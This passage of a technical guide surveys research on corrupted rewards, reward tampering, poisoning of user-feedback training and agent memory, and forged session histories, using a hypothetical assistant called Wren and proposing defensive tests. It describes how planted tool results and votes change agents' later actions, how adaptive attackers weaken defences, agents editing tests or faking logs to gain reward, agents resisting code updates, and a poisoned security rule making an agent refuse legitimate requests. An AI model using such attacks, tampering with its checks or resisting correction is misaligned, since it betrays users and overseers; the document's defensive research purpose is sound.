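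The 2019 version also gives most of the constants, which are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, the adviser takes an optimal action at least 10% of the time, the one unspecified constant is 1, and recoverable mistakes cause almost no loss. The bound then falls below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds about 460 billion steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, but the theorem can't serve as evidence that a particular product is safe. It is better read as a proof that an agent can avoid traps and corrupt states in principle, and as a statement of the conditions the adviser must meet.

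### An adviser who never goes near corruption

In this scheme, the agent stays out of corrupt states only because the adviser would never enter one. If the adviser sometimes would, the safety guarantee fails. Kosoy called this requirement unrealistic for humans, since it assumes an adviser who can already avoid any catastrophe.

In an online discussion in June 2019, Kosoy nevertheless defended the approach, arguing that an algorithm should avoid a state in which someone has scrambled the operator's brain to make the operator give high rewards, because there is no reason to explore it. The agent also does more than copy the adviser. It can act in a situation it has never seen if it is confident that the adviser might act the same way, and it can consistently choose the best of the adviser's possible actions, even if the adviser would choose it only sometimes. Kosoy conceded that real corruption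 comes in degrees and that a real adviser would, at best, avoid most of it. A later version might therefore limit how far the agent's behaviour can depart from the adviser's.

Kosoy has also defended starting from strong assumptions. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the method as solving a simplified problem that keeps some of the core difficulty and then relaxing the assumptions. The first version needed an adviser whose most likely action was the best one, while the second needed one who sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap.

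This works well against corruption that the agent's own actions would cause. If Wren could hack its reward channel, and no engineer advising it would ever do so, Wren would learn not to. But it works poorly against an attacker who acts independently, because the first condition on the list requires the chance of reaching a corrupt state to be exactly zero. If a criminal might take over the engineer's account on any given day, every action, however sensible, carries some chance of ending in a corrupt state, and no engineer can meet the condition.

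Kosoy's follow-up from November 2017, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, considers disasters that may strike at a steady rate. Every delay then risks a permanent loss, so the earlier 2017 conditions require an adviser who takes the best possible countermeasures at once. The follow-up divides uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where someone has dealt with it. It aims to provide a guarantee for an AI that can prevent disasters its operator could not prevent alone. For Wren, the equivalent would be to let the assistant help secure the engineer's account instead of assuming it is already secure.

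### Agents that tamper with their own reward

In the models so far, the corruption function is part of the environment. In a 2019 paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent has a reason to create the corruption itself. They distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function by altering either the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains that program. It can also falsify the program's input, like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Wren would be doing the first if it edited the tests, and the second if it faked a log file that the tests read.

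The analysis uses diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward it is trying to maximise, the agent gains nothing by changing the function. If there is such a chain, the agent might gain by changing the function, but the chain doesn't prove that it would.

The paper compares designs in a small grid world where the agent should collect diamonds. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes what the function rewards.

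| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rewards it will observe | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | Future states as today's function scores them | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The same, as if today's function would guide all its later actions | Gets corrected on the way and collects diamonds |
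| Direct learning | The reward the user intends, inferred from the user's data | Visits the user early and collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward function it would have ended up with under a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

For most of the designs, these results also assume that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions and that its score depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption fails if other people can read the function, because the agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

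The paper proposes guarding against false inputs by computing the reward from the agent's whole history or from its beliefs. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera lens still believes that the goal area is empty, so a reward based on beliefs gives it nothing. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. A history-based reward can in theory reward only one correct sequence of actions, but whoever writes the reward function must already know that sequence. Both methods also require an unaltered record of the agent's history.

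None of these designs protects against an outsider, and some make an outsider's work easier. The agent that ignores later changes has no reason to resist correction by the user, or by an attacker posing as the user. The agent that allows for later changes would guard its reward function against both the user and the attacker. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Once there is an attacker, the developer also needs a way to verify updates that doesn't rely on the agent. Direct learning has a related weakness because it needs a model of how the user's data relate to what the user wants, and the usual model, which assumes a roughly rational user, does not describe forged data.

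The paper leaves practical algorithms to later work. Until then, Wren's developer can at least score each task with a copy of the tests that Wren can't edit.

### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

In the 2017 paper, corruption depends on the state, so the shower gives a false reward on every visit. In most recent work, it depends on time. An attacker falsifies the reward in certain rounds, and the same action earns its true reward in others, so the learner can average the false rewards away. The mirror-image proof shows that this is impossible when the corruption is permanent.

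Some guarantees assume a limit on the number of corrupted rounds and others a limit on the number of corrupt states, and either type is usually worthless against an attack that only the other covers. An agent that stands in the shower for a million steps receives a million false rewards, which is more than any useful limit on corrupted rounds would allow. If a rater lies on one day in a hundred, the lies can eventually affect every state, so no useful limit on corrupt states would hold.

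**Is the corruption bounded, and does the developer know the bound?** The most precise recent answer comes from Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. A bandit problem is reinforcement learning without states: in each of *T* rounds the learner picks one of *K* actions and sees only that action's reward. Here *d* numbers describe each action, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The attacker can change each observed reward by at most 1 and all of them together by at most *C*. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Di and Gu's algorithm has a total regret of at most

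√(*dT* log *K*) + *dC*

The first term comes from learning itself and would remain without an attacker. Earlier work proved a lower bound that matches the second term, so no algorithm can fundamentally improve on it.

With *d* = 10, *K* = 1,000 and a million rounds, the first term, from learning, adds a loss of about 0.008 per round. If the attacker fully corrupts 1% of the rounds, the second term adds 0.1 per round. At 10% it adds 1, and the most a learner can lose per round is 2. Running for longer reduces only the first term, just as collecting more data does not remove the error in the contamination model. The learner must also know *C* in advance, but attackers don't disclose it.

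Agents that move between states face a similar limit. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes a version of Q-learning whose extra error is proportional to the corrupted share of the rewards, and proves that no method can avoid such error. It covers only false rewards and leaves false reports of the state the agent has reached to future work. This bound is stronger than the square-root bound from Pollatos and colleagues for environments that react to the agent's policy.

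**Can the attacker adapt?** In Di and Gu's terms, a weak attacker fixes the corruption for every action before the learner chooses, while a strong one first sees the choice and the uncorrupted reward. The difference matters a lot for standard algorithms, which give extra weight to rewards from actions they rarely try. If the learner tries an action 1% of the time, these algorithms multiply its reward by about 100. A strong attacker can wait until the learner tries that action and use its corruption budget then, when it has the most effect. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids the problem by limiting how much any one observation can shift its estimates. The attacker in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) can falsify its chosen rounds in any way, but must choose them before learning starts.

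Everitt and colleagues left changing corruption as an open question in 2017. Their argument for the simple quantilising agent still seems to hold if an attacker picks the corrupt states during exploration, because the proof depends only on how many of the high-scoring states are false when the agent makes its draw. Majority voting is more fragile, because an attacker who follows the agent and corrupts whichever state it is observing from can falsify every vote with only one corrupt state at a time. The limit *q* therefore has to cover every state the attacker corrupts during the whole run.

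| Guarantee | Limit on the corruption | Against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking between states | At most *q* corrupt states | Holds if *q* counts every state touched during the run |
| Random choice among good states | At most *q* corrupt states, with good ones common | Seems to hold if the attacker can't predict the draw |
| Delegation to an adviser | The adviser never leads the agent into corruption | Fails if the attacker can reach the adviser at any time |
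| Di and Gu's bandit algorithm | Total size *C*, known in advance | Holds, even if the attacker sees each action first |
| *Taming the Monster Every Context* | At most *C* rounds | Does not cover rounds chosen during learning |
| Reward-tampering designs | None; they remove the agent's own motive | Offer no protection against outsiders |

The guarantee against the strongest attacker therefore comes from the simplest setting, where no action has lasting consequences. It would suit a developer who uses customers' clicks to choose between a few styles of answer for Wren, since a bad choice leads to only one poor answer. It is unsuitable for deciding whether Wren should run a command that could delete a customer's database, because even a very small average regret allows a few disastrous actions. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) also notes that earlier regret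 bounds of this kind don't address whether the learner respects constraints. For such commands, the developer needs a rule that holds every time, such as requiring an engineer's approval, and must then protect that engineer's account separately.

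## How to test user feedback and agent memory after deployment

Wren keeps changing after release through users' ratings and its own notes. The ratings alter weights that every customer shares. A note affects only the user or team it belongs to, but it takes effect in the next session. An outsider can influence both through ordinary use, so securing the training data and the engineers' accounts is not enough.

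*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, after 16 hours online, because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets.

### What one user's votes can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model for everyone. Such a user can choose prompts and vote on the model's answers but can't write them. The attacker therefore asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the false one when it appears. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of tries, close to the 50% expected from a random choice.

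The researchers simulated the rest instead of attacking a live service. They mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones, trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on them, and asked it about the planted subjects without mentioning a coin. On two-choice questions, the model accepted a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and a false financial headline 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. Guessing would give 50%, so the training had made the model's answers about the animal unreliable rather than consistently false. On open questions, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining and repeated neither falsehood. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it answered only 16% of open questions falsely.

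Code was easier to corrupt. The planted habit was to switch off certificate checking, which confirms that a program has reached the right server. After training on the same number of poisoned ratings, the model did this in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks, while its general knowledge scores barely changed. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overriding what it knows. The coding result is the most worrying one for Wren's developer, because users ask Wren to write code.

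Honest votes gave little protection, since even with 10,000 of them in the training set, 100 poisoned ratings led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. The researchers think that honest votes on other subjects push the weights in unrelated directions and so do not cancel the effect of the poisoned ratings. Clean data can even help an attacker. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on poisoned examples did not pick up the hidden behaviour, but adding clean examples made it appear.

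The training method matters more than Hillel and colleagues acknowledge. Their main runs used KTO, which learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, they report far weaker effects of 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though they call these comparable to the KTO results.

For the attack to work on a real service, the provider would have to meet several conditions:

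- it trains on individual rated conversations, not just on totals;
- it keeps conversations in which the user dictated the possible answers;
- it accepts a hundred or more ratings on one subject from the same person;
- few honest users rate answers on that subject;
- later training does not undo the change.

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows that a large company has trained on users' clicks, but not that OpenAI's training would have met the attack's other conditions. Each condition also suggests a simple defence. If Wren's developer accepted at most five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit 200 ratings. Dropping every conversation whose prompt already contains the rated answer would stop the published version of the attack, though a subtler one might get through.

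To test the remaining defences, the developer can have staff accounts submit 200 ratings in favour of an unusual but harmless coding style. It can then run the normal update on two private copies of the model, one with those ratings and one without, and count how often each copy uses the style in ordinary coding tasks.

### How a false tool result returns from memory

A memory attack needs no training run. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two steps, one after each session and one before the next:

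memory after session *t* = *U*(memory after session *t* − 1, record of session *t*)

context for session *t* + 1 = *R*(memory after session *t*, request *t* + 1)

The update *U* covers everything the system does when it saves to memory, such as extracting facts, summarising or merging new entries with old ones. The retrieval step *R* selects the entries that seem relevant to the new request.

Suppose that in session 1 Wren reads a bug report containing a planted claim that the team uploads its build logs to a certain outside address. The bug report is a tool result, so it is part of the session's record, and *U* may save the claim as a fact about the team. In session 9 a user asks Wren to publish a build. Because the note concerns builds, *R* retrieves it and places it in the context next to the request. The bug report is no longer in the context, and unless the system recorded the source,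 nothing in the note distinguishes it from something the user once said. If Wren then uploads the logs, the record of session 9 contains the upload, and *U* may save that too, as an example of how the team works.

### From stored to acted upon

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) measured the stages of such an attack separately. The attacker can only plant text in something the user gives the assistant, such as a document or code repository, and can't reach the memory or the later conversation. One language model proposed attack texts and another criticised the failures, until the researchers had a reusable text that worked with many different false memories. They tested it on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, of which 500 aimed to change how the assistant talks and 200 to change what an agent does.

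When GPT-5.5 wrote its own memory, it stored 99.8% of the false memories about conversation, the highest figure in the paper, and 91.5% of those about actions. The second figure fell to 46.5% when a separate program decided what to save. The table shows what happened to these memories in a later session on a related subject. Its last column is the product of the other three.

| Model and type of false memory | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted upon, if retrieved | All three |
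|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, conversation | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, action | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5, action, separate program saves | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, action | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the rates at each stage gives 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69 for actions, compared with 0.50 for conversation. The memories it stored most often were therefore not the most dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6's total was low almost entirely because of the first stage, since it acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved.

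The product is only a rough estimate, because the researchers measured the later stages on memories they had placed in the store themselves. When they linked the stages, the success rate for actions in related sessions ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across six models, so none reached 69%. In unrelated sessions, the rate was at most 5.0%.

One stored memory can also get several chances. If a user has two related sessions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that GPT-5.5 acts at least once is

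0.915 × (1 − (1 − 0.96 × 0.79)²) ≈ 0.86

With more sessions, the figure approaches 0.915, the share initially stored. The true figure should rise more slowly, because a model that ignores a note once will probably ignore it again. Even so, a defence that only makes the model less likely to retrieve or follow the note loses value over time, while one that stops the note from being saved does not.

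### Why some agents are easier to poison

The design of the agent can matter as much as the model. In June 2026, Dash and colleagues, who set out the four routes into long-term memory, tested two agents running the same model on 3,240 cases. On average, OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted memories and HERMES stored 67%. Stored memories changed what the agent did in a follow-up session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% of the time in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

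HERMES loads its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. HERMES also saves more freely, storing plausible false facts that contained no command 65% of the time, compared with 8% for OpenClaw. Poisoning HERMES worked best through summaries of long sessions, where it succeeded 85% of the time. A claim that recurs in several inputs looks important enough to keep in the summary. For some fields, including email and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the poisoned text directly, so these rates don't show how often an agent would encounter it on its own.

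Dash and colleagues varied the attack and looked at one later session. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues varied the memory system and followed each agent through up to 60 tasks. They planted a single poisoned tool result in the first session and tuned its wording to each system. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna when all the tasks came from one field, such as banking.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Runs with at least one success |
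|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti was the safest, although it stored the poison every time and would have ranked last in a test that measured only storage. It keeps the original text but returns only short facts extracted from it, so an instruction can stay in the store without reaching the agent.

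The poison also spread to other memory entries. With A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison received at least one entry that the system had written or altered after the original attack. Deleting the original entry would have left those entries in place.

The attack succeeded less often when the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory and mixed tasks from different fields. No system then carried out the attack on more than 5.3% of later tasks, and Letta never did. But the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora. The share of runs is the more relevant measure for an attack that needs to work only once.

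### Attempts on real assistants

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A click sends the user's assistant a prepared prompt that asks for a summary and also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts of attempts don't show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed a recommendation. Help Net Security warns in *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* that saved instructions can affect later, unrelated conversations. Experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that such effects are uncommon and that the main risk is in conversations about the same kind of product.

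Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on public chat services. It planted the false memory in 24 of 25 cases on each of ChatGPT and Claude. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so the result shows that the live services are vulnerable but not how often an attack would work.

### What defences stop, and what they cost

Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. It also flagged 1% of harmless inputs, so if one document in 10,000 is poisoned, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each poisoned document and may still miss that document. Another detector, DataFilter, flagged 23% of the poisoned inputs and 53% of the harmless ones. Retraining or adapting the detectors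 for memory attacks modestly improved two of them but did not improve PromptArmor.

Checking records before the agent saves them works better. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,227 cases on ten models and compared three kinds of attack: a single harmful record, a harmful message split across several innocent-looking records, and a record that does nothing until a certain situation arises. The first three columns give the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

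| Defence | Single record | Split message | Dormant record | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Ranking memories by reliability of source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Standard filter for improbable text | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Combination of methods | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

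The consistency check nearly eliminated the simplest attack, but it is applied to each record alone, before the rest of the attack or the triggering situation exists. The combined defense adds checks at retrieval but still failed to stop about one in seven dormant attacks.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, also check memories both when saving and when retrieving them. Without a defence, their poisoned emails and calendar invitations entered memory about 98% of the time and changed later behaviour about 60% of the time. Their strictest saving policy, combined with a screen on retrieved memories, cut the attack's overall success to below 12% on average with three of the four models and to 20% with the weakest, while answer quality fell only slightly. They did not test attackers who know about the defence, and they chose the weights in its scoring rules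 by intuition. The rules also assign full trust to the user's statements, which could be a serious gap if an assistant treats the prepared prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button as the user's own words.

Attackers who know a defence can greatly weaken it. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine a system prompt that tells the model not to save memories from outside documents. On Kimi-K2.6, this cut the share of false conversational memories that the model stored from 95.0% to 6.2%. After the attackers revised their text against the new prompt, the share rose to 64.6%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share stayed at zero with the same defence, so a developer has to test the defence on the model it will use.

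Recording where a memory came from helps investigations, but using that record only to rank memories may achieve little. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), ranking memories from untrusted sources lower produced results statistically indistinguishable from having no defence. The paper concludes that this penalty had no usable setting, because an untrusted memory could never outrank a moderately relevant trusted one, even when the agent needed the untrusted one.

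*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of memory defences when nobody is attacking. A filter that reranks memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that justified withholding them. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but the margin of error allowed for a loss of up to 2.6 percentage points. Two of the other defences never intervened, so they had no side effects, but this does not show whether they would stop an attack.

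### Defences that learn the wrong lesson

Some defences write new rules after each attack, and an attacker can exploit this. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied one such defence, called SED. After each session, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes and stores a general rule against it, which it applies from then on.

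The researchers hid an instruction in content that an office agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified this as harmful. But the rule SED wrote was often too broad and treated membership changes as dangerous in themselves. The agent then completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with 50 of 50 when SED had learned from a different attack. It still completed all its unrelated tasks, and none of 60 further injection attempts succeeded.

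A single episode was enough, and further ones made no difference. As the agent did more harmless work, its success on legitimate requests recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. One malicious bug report that tricked Wren into giving a stranger access to a repository could later make it refuse to add a new engineer, and Wren would still score perfectly on the usual security tests.

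The attack works only if the agent follows the first injection. GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. More direct attacks on SED also failed. For example, forged logs that reported harm did not deceive its judge in any of ten cases. But the judge sometimes wrongly flagged legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, so SED can write a harmful rule without an attacker. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

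In a second set of runs, the poisoned agent completed 52% of legitimate requests, and two repairs raised that share. The first gave SED a matching example of a legitimate request when it wrote the rule, which raised the share to 82%. The second tested each new rule on eight generated legitimate requests and narrowed any rule that blocked too much, which raised it to 88%. With a different agent model, the first repair did better than the second, at 72% against 60%. Some refusals remained even when the rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously. Wren's developer should therefore test how the agent behaves under a new rule as well as checking the rule's wording.

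### Running the memory test

Wren's developer can test the whole chain with false notes that would do no damage, such as a wrong address on its own test network:

1. Fill a memory with several weeks of realistic sessions and make two identical copies, one of which will stay clean.
2. Plant the notes in tool results that Wren reads while using the other copy. Cover every route by which Wren saves, and phrase some notes as commands and others as plain facts. Split some across several sessions.
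3. Inspect the memory for the meaning of each note, since the system may have reworded it.
4. Run related and unrelated tasks on both copies, and log separately what Wren retrieves and what it does.
5. Whenever Wren acts on a note, remove that note from the context and repeat the request.
6. Turn on the defence, let the testers revise their notes against it, and repeat everything, including the ordinary tasks.
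7. Delete the original notes and search for copies.

The fifth step shows whether the note caused the action. When Gao and colleagues took this step, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the kind of attack. If a defence learns, the developer should also test it on legitimate requests of the same kind as the attack, both before and after it learns, and freeze its rules while measuring.

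A reassuring result may only mean that the attack was weak. GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of false conversational memories when Pulipaka and colleagues planted them in a fake user review, and 99.8% when they used their optimised text. An attack can also fail because the memory no longer works, so *Utility Under Attack* recommends reporting how useful the memory remains. Gao and colleagues tested a filter for improbable text that lowered ordinary accuracy by a third while stopping hardly any attacks.

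Comparisons between defences can mislead if anything other than the defence changes. Bhowmik earlier reported that a defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from running it on a different model from the baseline.

Papers also use the same label for different measures. Dash and colleagues use "RSR" for the share of stored memories that change behaviour, while Yang and colleagues use it for the share of all later tasks that retrieve the poison. Yang's figure already includes the runs that stored nothing, so multiplying it by the storage rate would count those failures twice and make the memory look safer than it is.

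## How to check recorded history, activations and weights

Poisoned notes and ratings reach Wren through channels its developer built on purpose. An attacker with deeper access can bypass those channels and directly edit the record of a session, the activations or the weights. Wren or its developer might notice the edit, but the theory of idealised agents and most experiments on language models give little reason to rely on Wren to notice it.

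### False memories that an agent can detect

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memory had changed. In their model, the memory is a list of past actions and observations. At every step, the environment, which includes any attacker, gives the agent the whole list and may have altered any part of it. The agent doesn't account for this possibility, and chooses its next action by applying a fixed rule, its policy, to whatever the list contains. A memory is true if it has one entry for every step so far and each new version extends the last without changing it, and counterfeit otherwise.

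A deterministic agent can prove that some counterfeit histories are false. It always acts the same way on the same memory, so it can work out what it would have done at each point in its recorded history. If the history contains an action that its policy would not have chosen, someone has altered it. A false observation passes this check unless it would have led the agent to act differently from what was recorded.

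A second theorem shows that even a long record of complicated behaviour can be faked. The environment runs without tampering for *N* steps, deletes the last half of the new entries, changes the final observation that remains, and starts again. The agent did take every action left in the record in response to the entries before it, so recomputing those actions does not expose the tampering. With *N* = 10, every ten steps add only five entries. After 1,000 steps the agent remembers 500, and the environment has altered its memory 100 times. The number of undetected alterations can therefore grow in proportion to time.

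This also lets the environment learn more from the agent than the agent has a record of revealing. An attacker who could rewind Wren's sessions might show it a malicious file, watch it refuse, rewind and try a different file. Wren would have no memory of the earlier attempts, so the repetition could not make it suspicious.

### Deceiving an agent that has a clock

Deleting entries from an agent's recorded history leaves it too short, which an agent with a trustworthy clock would notice. The forger then has to supply a false history of the right length, which requires predicting the actions the agent would have taken in that false past.

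A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, is itself easy to predict. If every observation is 0 in one world and 1 in another, the agent soon predicts perfectly in either world, and its actions settle into a pattern that a program can compute. An environment can start with the first world's history, replace it with the second's, and keep switching at every step. Both histories have the right length and the right actions, so the deception can continue forever. Orseau and Ring make the same argument for a reward-seeking agent, because in some environments it stops exploring and becomes predictable. Making it explore forever may not help, since it must still spend most of its time collecting rewards, and a forger who can predict those times can swap its history then.

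They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent, which acts to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, is different because a forger cannot consistently predict its actions. Suppose a forger could. Two possible worlds might respond identically to the predicted action and differently to another. The agent would never try the other action, so it would never learn which world it was in. But an earlier result shows that this agent does eventually learn such things. The environment can therefore make only finitely many alterations that match both the clock and the policy.

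Orseau and Ring present these claims about the three agents as arguments rather than proofs. They also acknowledge a gap in the last one, because a forger might turn a genuine history into a false one by a mechanical rule, without predicting anything. Finitely many alterations could also include one at the worst possible moment.

A real system can use a secret key instead of unpredictable behaviour. If Wren's harness signs each entry with a key the attacker doesn't have, the attacker can't add a valid entry, however well they predict Wren. Orseau and Ring doubt that an agent could protect itself by encrypting its memory, because this works at best in environments that let the agent write to that memory. Wren's developer has an easier task and can keep the key on a separate machine. That machine should also keep a count of the entries, because every entry left in a shortened history still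 has a valid signature.

### Why acting at random can help

A third theorem describes an environment in which every deterministic agent does badly. For the first two steps, the environment gives the agent the same memory, *m*, and no reward. From then on, the agent gets a reward of 1 for any action other than the one it took at step 2. If it repeats that action, it gets no reward and the environment gives it *m* again.

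Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and the agent's policy chooses left when its memory is *m*. It goes left at step 2. At step 3 its memory is again *m*, so it goes left again, earns 0 and gets *m* back. This repeats forever, so its average reward is 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step differs from its step-2 action half the time, so it averages 1/2.

With |*A*| possible actions, an agent that picks uniformly at random repeats the step-2 action with probability 1/|*A*|, and therefore

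average reward = 1 − 1/|*A*|

The paper gives the random agent's average reward as 1/|*A*|, which appears to be a slip for 1 − 1/|*A*|. The two formulas agree for two actions, but with ten actions the random agent averages 0.9, not 0.1. The theorem holds with either formula, but the corrected one makes it stronger, because the random agent's advantage approaches the maximum of 1 as the number of actions grows.

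An agent that chooses its actions at random, however, can't prove a history false by recomputing those actions. It can only calculate how likely they were, and Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent should check its past. Wren has this problem too, since language models usually pick each word at random from a list of weighted options. The developer can avoid this by storing the random numbers from each session on a separate machine and replaying the session there.

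Orseau and Ring also considered an agent that knows its memory may be false. The agent has to judge how likely each possible environment was to produce its current memory. That likelihood depends on the agent's past actions, which depended on earlier memories it no longer has, so the calculation has no natural starting point. Orseau and Ring suggested averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, but suspected there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

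### When the code can change too

All of these checks assume that the agent's code has stayed the same. If an attacker changes the policy as well as the history, the two can agree perfectly. After a legitimate update, a true history may look false because the new policy would have acted differently.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered an environment that can read and write the agent's code. They also gave the agent a "delusion box" that lets it replace its own observations. A reward-seeking agent would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. It starts using the box by the time it believes the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. For *r* = 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

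From then on, only a change to its code can lower the agent's reward. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the code can only be replaced by a program that always takes the same action and sets its own observed reward to 0. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. Such an agent would resist the developer's updates as well as an intruder's changes.

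The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the delusion box. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent can't fake new knowledge because it already knows what it would be faking. But the 2011 version could mistake noise for knowledge and stare at a detuned television forever. The agent would also still protect its code, since an altered agent might stop learning. Orseau expects future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to modify them and thinks their designers should plan for them.

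In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's code and memory, and finally let it run the agent's computations too. An environment that contains the agent's code can behave differently depending on that code, so for any reward-seeking agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. As with corrupt rewards, no guarantee is possible without some assumption about what the attacker can do.

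Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the wider problem of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is made of parts that can change, and it needs grounds to trust its future self, which is also part of its environment. They also warn that an agent's own parts may conflict. A subsystem that pursues results might deceive the one that forms beliefs, which would corrupt the agent's state without outside interference.

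In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always turns left because it expects that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong. They use the example to show a bad way of reasoning about actions one doesn't take. It doesn't model hardware failure, so handling it well doesn't show that a proposal can withstand damaged memory.

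### What an attacker has to reach

Each kind of tampering with a language model requires a different level of access and has its own check. None of the checks below relies on the model's judgement.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session history or reasoning text | Stored sessions, or an interface that accepts text as the model's own | Signed, numbered entries, with the count kept elsewhere | False material that the harness itself recorded, such as a planted tool result |
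| Activations | The program that runs the model | Replaying sessions on a separate machine | Sessions that nobody replays |
| Weights in a file | The file store or release system | A signed checksum, verified on loading | A backdoor learned before signing |
| Weights in a server's memory | The running server, or sometimes another program on the same hardware | Error-correcting memory and repeated checksums | A change that the attacker reverses between checks |

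### Altered conversations and reasoning

Altering text requires the least access. Some services let a caller write the beginning of the model's answer (a prefill) or insert whole earlier turns attributed to the model.

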